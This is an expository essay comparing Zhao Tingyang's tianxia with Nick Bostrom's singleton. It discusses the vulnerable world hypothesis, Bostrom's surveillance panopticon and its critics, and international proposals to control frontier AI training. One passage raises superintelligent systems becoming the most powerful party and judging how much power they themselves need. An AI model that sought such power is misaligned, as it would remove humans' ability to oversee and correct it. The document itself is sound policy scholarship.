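# Tianxia and AI-risk proposals for a singleton or global surveillance

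## What are tianxia and a singleton, and why compare them?

Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven") is an old Chinese word for the world and for a political order that includes all of it. Since the early 2000s, the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang has been developing it into a theory of world order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "singleton" to a world with one decision-maker at the top. The term belongs to writing on catastrophic technology, especially artificial intelligence, in which some authors doubt that anything weaker than a single world authority could keep humanity safe.

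Zhao and Bostrom start from much the same complaint, that states pursue their own interests and nobody looks after the world as a whole, even though some dangers cross every border. In an arms race between two countries, for example, each might prefer that neither build the new weapon, but both build it because neither can stop alone without the risk that the other carries on. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, suggests that problems of this kind may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top level, and adds that arms races are costly even when no war follows. Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, speaks of a "failed world" in which no single country can succeed. He calls the United Nations an agora without a polis, meaning a public square without a city. In his view it does not help much because it has no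 authority over states, whose delegates go there to bargain, and it cannot restrain a superpower.

Bostrom and Zhao disagree about the cause of the problem. Bostrom describes a structural problem that could trap even perfectly thoughtful governments. Zhao also blames the structure, but he thinks a habit of mind lies behind it. He argues that Western political thought took the state as its largest unit and never worked out what anyone should do for the world, so the failure of world politics is ultimately a failure of philosophy. Readers persuaded by Bostrom will therefore look for an agency with enough power, while those persuaded by Zhao will also want people to think differently and may hope that less power will then be enough, though this is only a hope at this stage.

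The danger from AI makes the comparison topical. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run them. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) treated it as a speculative prospect that would raise many political problems if it came. Some writers use a more demanding definition. In Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world concerned about superintelligence?"), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes superintelligence as something that outdoes human intelligence in every respect, comes close to being a form of life and develops its own consciousness.

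Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its own territory, which no outside body may overrule without the state's consent. A world government would be a single government able to make and enforce laws for all states, roughly as a national government does for its provinces.

Any serious attempt to control AI worldwide must deal with national sovereignty, because a system that one country permits can do damage in all the others. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even if the world agreed on limits to AI, it is unclear how anyone would enforce them without global surveillance of every use of the technology, or whether a durable global regime is possible. It concludes that the United States should put most of its effort into domestic governance. Three Chinese scholars also seemed to see very little room for a grand bargain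 among the great powers, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, a newsletter's digest of their conversation in the Communist Party's newspaper.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. He used it in informal remarks that he published in 2002 and wrote them up in the note of 2005, which appeared in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006. A singleton in his sense is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Among the powers of that agency are

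- the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
- the ability to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

He needs both because neither would end an arms race alone. Even if nobody could overthrow the body, the race would continue if it could not get anyone to stop building a weapon. Stopping the weapon today would only postpone the race if a strong member could break away tomorrow.

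Very different worlds could count as singletons, because the definition doesn't specify who decides, how they decide, or whether the governed ever agreed. A world dictatorship could be one, and so could a democratic world republic whose elected representatives choose its goals while a great variety of people inside it pursue their own. A superintelligent machine would be one if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom imagines that its subjects might hardly notice it, because it could limit itself to enforcing a few background conditions such as security.

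The oddest candidate for a singleton is a set of norms with no ruler. Suppose a moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people accept it and can check on one another well enough, outsiders do better by joining, so they join and the code becomes universal. If it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts it as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values.

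World government is therefore only one type of singleton, and not every world government qualifies. Bostrom excludes one that rules the whole Earth while independent space colonies lie within reach. By the same reasoning, a world government that a heavily armed member could safely defy would not count, regardless of its formal powers.

Bostrom argues that all singletons could solve global coordination problems, and he thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. He says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. When a state today ruins its economy or oppresses its people, rivals may overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its subjects can emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run country next door. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because no country would be outside it. Surveillance and other security technologies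 might also let it suppress every internal challenge permanently. Later writers discuss this outcome as lock-in, meaning that a regime or a set of values can no longer be removed or changed. Bostrom has nonetheless since argued, in his vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be some future technology that would almost certainly devastate a civilization without strong policing and global governance.

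### The three meanings of tianxia

The word *tianxia* occurs on bronzes of the Zhou dynasty and in early classics such as the *Book of Odes* and the *Analects* of Confucius, as the historian Peter Zarrow notes in a review of Zhao's main book (Zarrow (2025), in *All under Heaven*). English translators have rendered it either literally or, based on how people used it, as "empire", which in practice meant China. Zhao rejects the second translation. Classical Chinese has a separate word for a state, *guo*, and he insists that *tianxia* means the world, not a state of any size.

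Zhao reads *tianxia* as having three meanings at once, which he called a "trinity" in *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia, 天下)* (2006).

For Zhao, tianxia is all the land under the sky. It is also the hearts of the peoples, meaning a common choice or general sentiment that they share, and a political system with a world institution that keeps universal order. The land exists whatever anyone does, but it becomes a human world, in his sense, only when it is governed by an institution that reflects what all peoples feel and accept. No such institution exists, so he concludes that the Earth is still a "non-world".

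Zhao's concept of tianxia includes some kind of consent, while Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not. An empire that conquered every country and could never fall would be a singleton, because it would have both of the powers on Bostrom's list. On Zhao's account, it would hold only the land, because ruling the world is not the same as possessing it.

How much that difference matters depends on how anyone could tell whether the hearts of the peoples had been won. Zhao's 2009 paper gives no test, though his later book briefly proposes voting. The definition alone cannot distinguish a ruler who has universal acceptance from one who only claims it, because the two may look alike from outside.

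Zhao traces tianxia to a problem the Zhou faced about 3,000 years ago. They had led a rebellion against the cruel last king of the Shang, and about 1,000 tribes of differing cultures now looked to them for leadership. The Zhou numbered fewer than 70,000, by the estimate he gives, and the Shang more than a million, so the Zhou could not rule by force. According to Zhao, their leaders therefore designed an order that the other tribes would have their own reasons to support, and based the right to rule on good government, a doctrine known as the mandate of heaven. Their "world" was the part of East Asia they knew. The dynasty lasted about eight centuries, but the system declined during the last five and ended in 221 BC, when the first emperor of the Qin annexed the other states. Zhao writes this history as a philosopher, and Zarrow suspects that he prettifies the past. In Zarrow's own reading,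 tianxia historically served to legitimate empire and make it seem normal.

### Zhao Tingyang and his critics

Zhao was born in Guangdong in 1961 and is a professor at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. He set out the theory in Chinese papers in 2003 and then in a 2005 book, *The Tianxia System: An Introduction to the Philosophy of a World Institution*. In his 2009 essay he restated it for an international audience, and that year he also published a wider work of political philosophy, *Investigations of the Bad World*. His fullest treatment is *Tianxia de dangdaixing*, published in Chinese in 2016 and translated into English by Joseph Harroff as *All under Heaven* (2021). He also published a shorter English book, *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance*, in 2019 and a Chinese book on artificial intelligence in 2022.

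Zhao would keep states and leave them sovereign over most matters, but add a "world sovereignty" over questions that affect all humanity. This is a somewhat ironic proposal from a Chinese philosopher. A chapter in *Imaginaries of Connectivity* recounts how the Western idea of sovereignty displaced tianxia in China after its defeats in the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, and then gave the country an effective defence against Western imperialism. A genuine world sovereignty would limit that defence for China as much as for any other country.

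Many critics hear "tianxia" as a polite name for Chinese dominance. China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025) argues that the content of tianxia matters less to the Chinese state than its usefulness for discrediting an American-led order. Zarrow, a tough reviewer, thinks that some of the wider tianxia literature does provide cover for expansion, but that Zhao's work clearly does not. Both judgements can be right, because a government can use a theory that its author meant sincerely. Anyone assessing the theory as a safeguard has to allow for that use.

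### Another institution, another justification or another name

Suppose a world body could find any large data centre on Earth and shut it down. Tianxia might differ from the singleton in the *institution* it recommends. A tianxia order would then have no such body, or would let its members take the power back. Or tianxia might differ only in the *justification*. The body could be the same, but people would have a better reason to obey it, perhaps because it excluded nobody and answered to a standard of benefit for all. Or tianxia might differ in neither, and "harmony" would be just a more attractive *name* for the same power held by the same people.

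Zhao's vocabulary leaves the matter open. The Asian Review of Books' review of *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* stresses that his subject is governance, not government, which sounds like a different institution. Yet the 2009 paper calls the Zhou centre a "world government" and faults the United Nations for not being one.

Showing that a tianxia order is a singleton would not settle much, because a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship are both singletons, yet they differ in substance. It is harder to find out who would hold the power to stop a dangerous technology, and whether anyone could in practice remove a ruler who had forfeited the right to rule.

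Few works seem to connect the two subjects directly, and the main ones are Zhao's own writings on AI. Jeffrey Ding introduced one of Zhao's essays to English readers in a newsletter, *The Bostrom of China?*. Ding was then translating Chinese work on AI at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where Bostrom also worked. The newsletter lists a tianxia system among Zhao's conditions for safe superintelligence, but compares him with Bostrom only in its title. Xuejian Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of the 2022 book, reports Zhao's claim that only a tianxia system can manage the world's technological risks. Zhou sees global authority to limit high-risk behaviour as a significant use of such a system, which is very close to what Bostrom wants a singleton for. Tang (2025), in *All Under Heaven?*, mentions Chinese proposals for AI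 governance "sometimes dubbed" digital tianxia, without identifying the proposals or who calls them that. Beyond such passages, the comparison has to be inferred from two literatures. Bostrom's note does not mention tianxia, and Zhao's 2009 paper argues with Kant, Habermas and the American empire but does not discuss AI.

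## Why do some writers on catastrophic risk call for world government and surveillance?

Bostrom defined the singleton in 2005 without claiming that humanity needed one to survive, but *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) came much closer to that claim. The worry that an invention could destroy its inventors is older than the paper. LessWrong's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference page on a discussion site, cites a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as arguably an early version. Bostrom stated the idea precisely and then argued that most of the obvious remedies would fail.

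### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or both good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either always or by default, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

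His main example is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. He imagines that instead anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

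Szilard would struggle to keep this secret. If he asked other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few would agree, and explaining would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded Einstein and then the American government, and the government banned nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder why. Some would work it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Banning the ingredients would work no better. A government could seize batteries and stop glass production, but it could not realistically get rid of metal, and broken glass would remain available for a long time. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, and others would do the same.

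Bostrom expects the authorities to end up using paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot for anyone who keeps the materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Nobody in 1933 knew which of these worlds they lived in. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 at wholesale prices. Bombs stay out of private hands because the material is hard to get, not because the energy is expensive. The thought experiment makes it vivid that physics could have allowed cheap bombs, but it is not evidence that some equally cheap weapon exists.

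### What the hypothesis claims

Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills 15 per cent of the world's people or does equivalent harm, such as cutting world GDP by more than half for over a decade. In 2019, 15 per cent of the world's people was more than a billion. As a share of population, that death toll is over double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when things would be bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance, or who value living in a sovereign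 state, would reasonably accept drastic measures.

The semi-anarchic default condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
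- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly where states think their vital security is at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Very many people and states act on a wide range of recognizably human motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

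The first two features are powers the civilization lacks, and the third is a fact about its people. Changing any of the three would take it out of the condition, so the hypothesis does not imply that a civilization is doomed. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Who would have to be stopped

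The remedy is a police force or a world authority, depending on who would do the damage. Bostrom distinguishes four cases, numbered 0, 1, 2a and 2b.

"Easy nukes" is the example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If the same team could spend that year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilization would probably not last long. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which is more than 7,700 people in a world of 7.7 billion. The threat of punishment will not stop them, so the police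 have to reach them before they act.

Type-2a concerns states with ordinary motives. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because nobody could find and sink all of a rival's submarines at once. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. The side that strikes first mostly survives while the other is destroyed, so each may attack because it fears that the other will. Better domestic surveillance doesn't solve this, since the state is itself the dangerous party, and it may make things worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on their ability to tax, conscript and indoctrinate their own people. An authority above states would help if it could order them all to disarm and then inspect them, or could keep its own arsenal in case one of them rearmed.

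Bostrom also places the race to build superintelligence here. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. He makes this point only in a note, and otherwise lists AI as one of several technologies that might produce such a black ball. The point still matters for the argument about AI, because in this version the danger comes from governments and companies behaving normally rather than from a lunatic whom the police could catch.

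In a Type-2b case, many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that temperatures rise by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. Because no single emitter matters much, a government could tolerate a few cheats and fine polluters afterwards, so it would not normally need to prevent each act in advance. It would need other governments to do the same, and an effective global institution could compel those that preferred to leave the effort to others.

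Type-0 is an accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this and found the chance negligible, but such analyses can be wrong. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Bostrom stipulates that the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, to keep this type separate from a failure of coordination. This fits his hypothesis rather awkwardly, because if a perfectly coordinated world would still run the experiment, leaving the semi-anarchic condition would not prevent the disaster.

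| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people, by accident | Little direct help | Helps only if it enforces a wise precaution |
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people bent on destruction | Essential | Needed if some states will not police their people |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Unclear, and perhaps harmful | Essential |
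| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each slightly | Usually unnecessary | Essential if some states refuse to act |

Some dangers require both remedies. Suppose one person with a germ could cause a pandemic that killed billions. A single country that refused to monitor its citizens would then endanger everyone, even if it refused for an admirable reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other governments would have to force it to comply, so the argument for worldwide policing leads to an argument for world authority.

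### Why not stop inventing, or change people's motives?

Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection.

Stopping technology altogether would mean stopping inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. It would also itself be a disaster, since humanity would stagnate permanently. A more modest policy, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This could give humanity valuable time, but it would not help for long if destruction remained much easier than defence.

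Changing motives works even less well against a Type-1 danger. If one determined person is enough to cause the catastrophe, reducing the number of such people achieves nothing until none are left. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reasoning is that nobody knows in advance how many destroyers a black ball would require, and each power of ten seems about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty covers four powers of ten, that removes roughly 0.3/4 of the probability, or 7.5 percentage points, which is within his range.

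Bostrom does a similar exercise for Type-2b vulnerabilities. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it some fraction of annual income, and civilization collapses if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent instead of 1, they would escape only those disasters in which the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

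Changing attitudes is more promising with states, because there are few of them. "Safe first strike" would be far less alarming if the nuclear powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. On Bostrom's reasoning, a change of outlook among a few governments could do real good against an arms race, while even a very large change among the public would do little to stop a lone killer with a cheap weapon. Bostrom was not writing about Zhao, but his reasoning is relevant to Zhao's hope that people will learn to think differently about the world.

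Narrower measures have gaps too. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery, and controls on materials fail when the ingredients, such as glass, are already everywhere. Extra caution by one country does not restrain others. The remaining options are policing and global governance, which Bostrom thinks would together handle most of the vulnerabilities.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive the policing might have to be. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI software interprets them in real time from the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex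 staffed around the clock, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to provide a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them, as in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

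He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would be $1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The difference hardly matters to his case.

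The $140 matters more, and Bostrom offers it only as a supposition. Cameras and data storage get cheaper every year, but freedom officers do not. The following figures are illustrative and are not his. If the software raised one false alarm per wearer per year, and an officer needed ten minutes to deal with each, the system would require about 440,000 eight-hour shifts a day, which is quite affordable. If it raised one per wearer per day, the system would require 160 million shifts a day, and the entire $1.08 trillion would pay about $18 for each shift. The cost therefore depends heavily on the software's false alarm rate.

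Bostrom thinks that at the cost he estimates, the surveillance system would probably save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on courts and prisons. It might come about gradually, as people accepted one convenient form of monitoring after another, or it might follow a shock. If "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, he expects the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

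Bostrom suggests that states could build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Waiting for a shock might leave too little time, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. A laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to use it to make a weapon. Global agreements are also slow. Throughout the Cold War, the superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and together they spent well over $10 trillion on their nuclear arsenals, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

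### What he concedes

A system of this kind is dangerous even if unused, and Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a warning by Sanchez (2013) that an architecture of surveillance would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Despots could use it against rebels, and a majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. Everyone might become duller and more guarded if they thought somebody was recording what they said. A world government could fall to a bad ideology or a special interest, and like any singleton, it would have no outside rivals. It would also be further from ordinary people than any national government.

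To reduce these risks, Bostrom proposes what he calls structured transparency, in which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they legitimately needed. He leaves open how likely this is to work. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. This is plausible, but a government that wanted the system for other reasons would make the same argument.

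Bostrom claims only to have given a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, one that other reasons might outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. As a crude model, suppose that probability is *p* and that, if the hypothesis is true, the measures would avert a loss *L*. Suppose they also add a probability *q* of lasting tyranny, with a loss *T*. On these considerations alone, the measures are worth having if *pL* is greater than *qT*. Bostrom discusses *p* and *L* but says very little about *q*. Since *T* could be about as large as *L*, a small *p* cannot justify freedom tags without an argument that *q* is smaller still.

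He also limits the powers he defends. Police would need to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and the global authority would need to settle only the gravest disputes between states. For the near term, he suggests much smaller steps, such as tracking biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

Bostrom, however, requires almost no legitimacy. His hypothesis would only need one superpower to become dominant enough to impose emergency measures on everybody else, even by means that are not fully legitimate. He says someone may want legitimacy for other reasons, but the threat of a black ball is not a reason to require it. Zhao, by contrast, includes the acceptance of the peoples in his definition of a world order.

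### Is the danger real?

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the working paper in November 2018, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, as many people in the technology world were then saying. He added a remark by Anders Sandberg, who had checked an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. By that index, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons require large support teams.

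Bostrom can answer that his hypothesis does not predict a trend, since the urn might yield white balls for centuries and then a black one. Nielsen illustrates this with an imagined planet whose inhabitants could learn nothing about their danger from centuries of safety. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere, and its sand consists of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one and would find the idea absurd. But anyone who knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sand alight, and the burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen.

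A long safe record rules out a high risk per invention but leaves open a considerable risk overall. Suppose people have made 500 million inventions and none was a black ball. Then the chance per invention is probably below 3 in 500 million, because at that rate there would have been a 95 per cent chance of drawing one already. But at the same rate, the next 500 million inventions would also have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Hanson's complaint still has force, because Bostrom's reason is only as strong as the probability of a black ball, and the lack of evidence that danger is growing is fair grounds for a low estimate.

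Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law. More governance would prevent some unlikely disasters and cause others, and weighing them may be very hard. He objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance but not for new drawbacks. Bostrom would reply that he acknowledges covering only one side. That is a good defence of the paper, but not of citing it as a reason to build the panopticon.

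A further objection is that hardly anyone has both the motive and the means. Terrorist groups usually want something, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want to end the world for its own sake are much rarer, and may be less competent and worse connected. People already seem able to do terrible things, yet they seldom do. Bostrom can reply that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. More importantly, a Type-1 technology by definition gives the means to almost anybody. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that such a technology is near, but not that it would be fatal if it came.

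### Would freedom or foresight do better?

Much of the later discussion has taken place online. The EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, has a page on the *vulnerable world hypothesis* whose listed posts include "Open-source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis" (2023). One criticism on the forum appeals to Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty and rapid technological progress. On this view, dangerous inventions often have antidotes, and faster invention may bring them sooner. For example, cheap vaccines or better protective equipment might defeat a man-made plague without anybody wearing a camera.

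Inventing things faster only slightly improves the chance of having an antidote in time. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls in random order, one of them black and one its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two balls have a 1/11 chance of landing in the same handful, so the chance that the antidote arrives no later than the black ball rises from 50 per cent to about 54.5. Even that gain assumes that people can use an antidote as soon as they invent it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

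The same critics have a better argument about the state. Governments often choose not to solve problems they know how to solve because a well-organized minority profits from them, as with farm subsidies. A world government could likewise have the power to prevent disasters without wanting to use it. It would have strong reasons to keep nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, to look for new instruments of control, and to suppress any invention that threatened its position. It could cause the kind of catastrophe it was set up to prevent. Bostrom mentions that governance might increase total vulnerability and that a world government might drift away from the public interest, but he doesn't solve this problem, which directly affects the neglected *q*.

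The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes less drastic measures, which he describes as additions to Bostrom's framework. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he complains that the urn metaphor makes invention look like a lottery. He would map possible technologies and their connections, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and use the map to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to car repair, which looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do but is routine for a mechanic. The map would draw on patent analysis, surveys of experts and methods for ranking technologies under uncertainty.

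Bostrom could accept most of this. He admits that the simple urn leaves out foresight, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. But he also says that assessing a risk reduces it only if someone acts on the assessment. If the map showed a black ball at the end of a profitable branch of research, somebody would still have to stop every laboratory in the world from pursuing it, which is again an argument for global governance. The map might also be dangerous, because it would list the worst things anyone could invent. Szilard faced this difficulty with his colleagues.

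Ćirković's second point, which is harder to answer, is that totalitarianism creates people who want to destroy everything. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. If surveillance slid into tyranny, it might enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify more surveillance. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković calls for more research. Bostrom could also reply that if halving the number of destroyers reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as he calculates, doubling it should add only about as much. That reply holds as long as the surveillance works, but it would fail if some of the newly embittered people were freedom officers.

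Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but wants to keep a liberal society. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such fatal capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even in the semi-anarchic condition, and he sees a range of positions in between. He wants markets to reward protective technology, perhaps with a tax on dangerous AI, and raises the possibility of "provably beneficial surveillance", which is more a goal than a design.

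*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on AI, notes that better surveillance could catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup, but it treats surveillance and world government mainly as ways that values might become locked in. It describes two routes to a world government. One country or coalition might grow stronger than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger governance to manage rapid progress and avoid a race. Either way, the new government's constitution could last for an extremely long time.

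*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Bostrom under an open research question about the least a country would have to do inside other countries to keep the world stable. Its example is surveillance by AI. It adds that if an American national project to build advanced AI succeeded, people could leave the question to future superintelligent systems. Those systems would then be the most powerful party in the world, so they would be judging how much power they themselves needed.

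## What would central control of frontier AI look like?

Bostrom's panopticon has to watch everybody because, in his "easy nukes" scenario, anybody can find the materials for a bomb. Frontier AI is much harder to make. It takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can produce and which use enough electricity for outsiders to notice. An authority that wanted to prevent a dangerous AI could therefore start by controlling the chips, without monitoring most people.

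Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. One would move all advanced research into a single international laboratory. Another would ban large training runs by treaty. The third relies on rival states being ready to sabotage each other's projects, with no common authority.

These proposals all rely on the difference between training a model and running it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a trillion trillion steps.

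### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a laboratory that would be the only institution on Earth allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) They argue that inspecting a finished system may be too late, since it might become dangerous during training, so control has to start earlier. They also argue that safer designs are likely to be slower or weaker than careless ones and therefore lose in a competitive market, but a laboratory without competitors could still use them.

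Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set limit, and would check that other members did the same. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also keep a directory of AI chips and stop exports of chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or that broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

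The laboratory's own scientists would be watched most closely. They would undergo strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", work in compartmentalised teams, risk prison if they leaked secrets, and be barred from similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large programme can keep a secret. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product as well as the design.

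The proposal is vaguest about who would be in charge. The United States and China might champion the laboratory, and every country could join and share the benefits, but the proposal has no voting rule and no procedure for leaving. Only a selected group would see the most advanced research, and the laboratory would vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from member states. A small country would give up the right to build advanced AI in return for a promised share of the benefits. *Taking control* (2023), which combines the same laboratory with a worldwide cap on compute, presents it as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI, but that claim is hard to assess without knowing who would vote.

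Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether states would agree to their proposal. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries might start with national bans and then base a treaty on them.

### A treaty that caps training

A treaty could impose the ban without creating the laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. A much fuller one came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, which they think could be decades. Their draft has fifteen articles,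 and its main limits on new training are simple:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty bans training;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, training needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list;
- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

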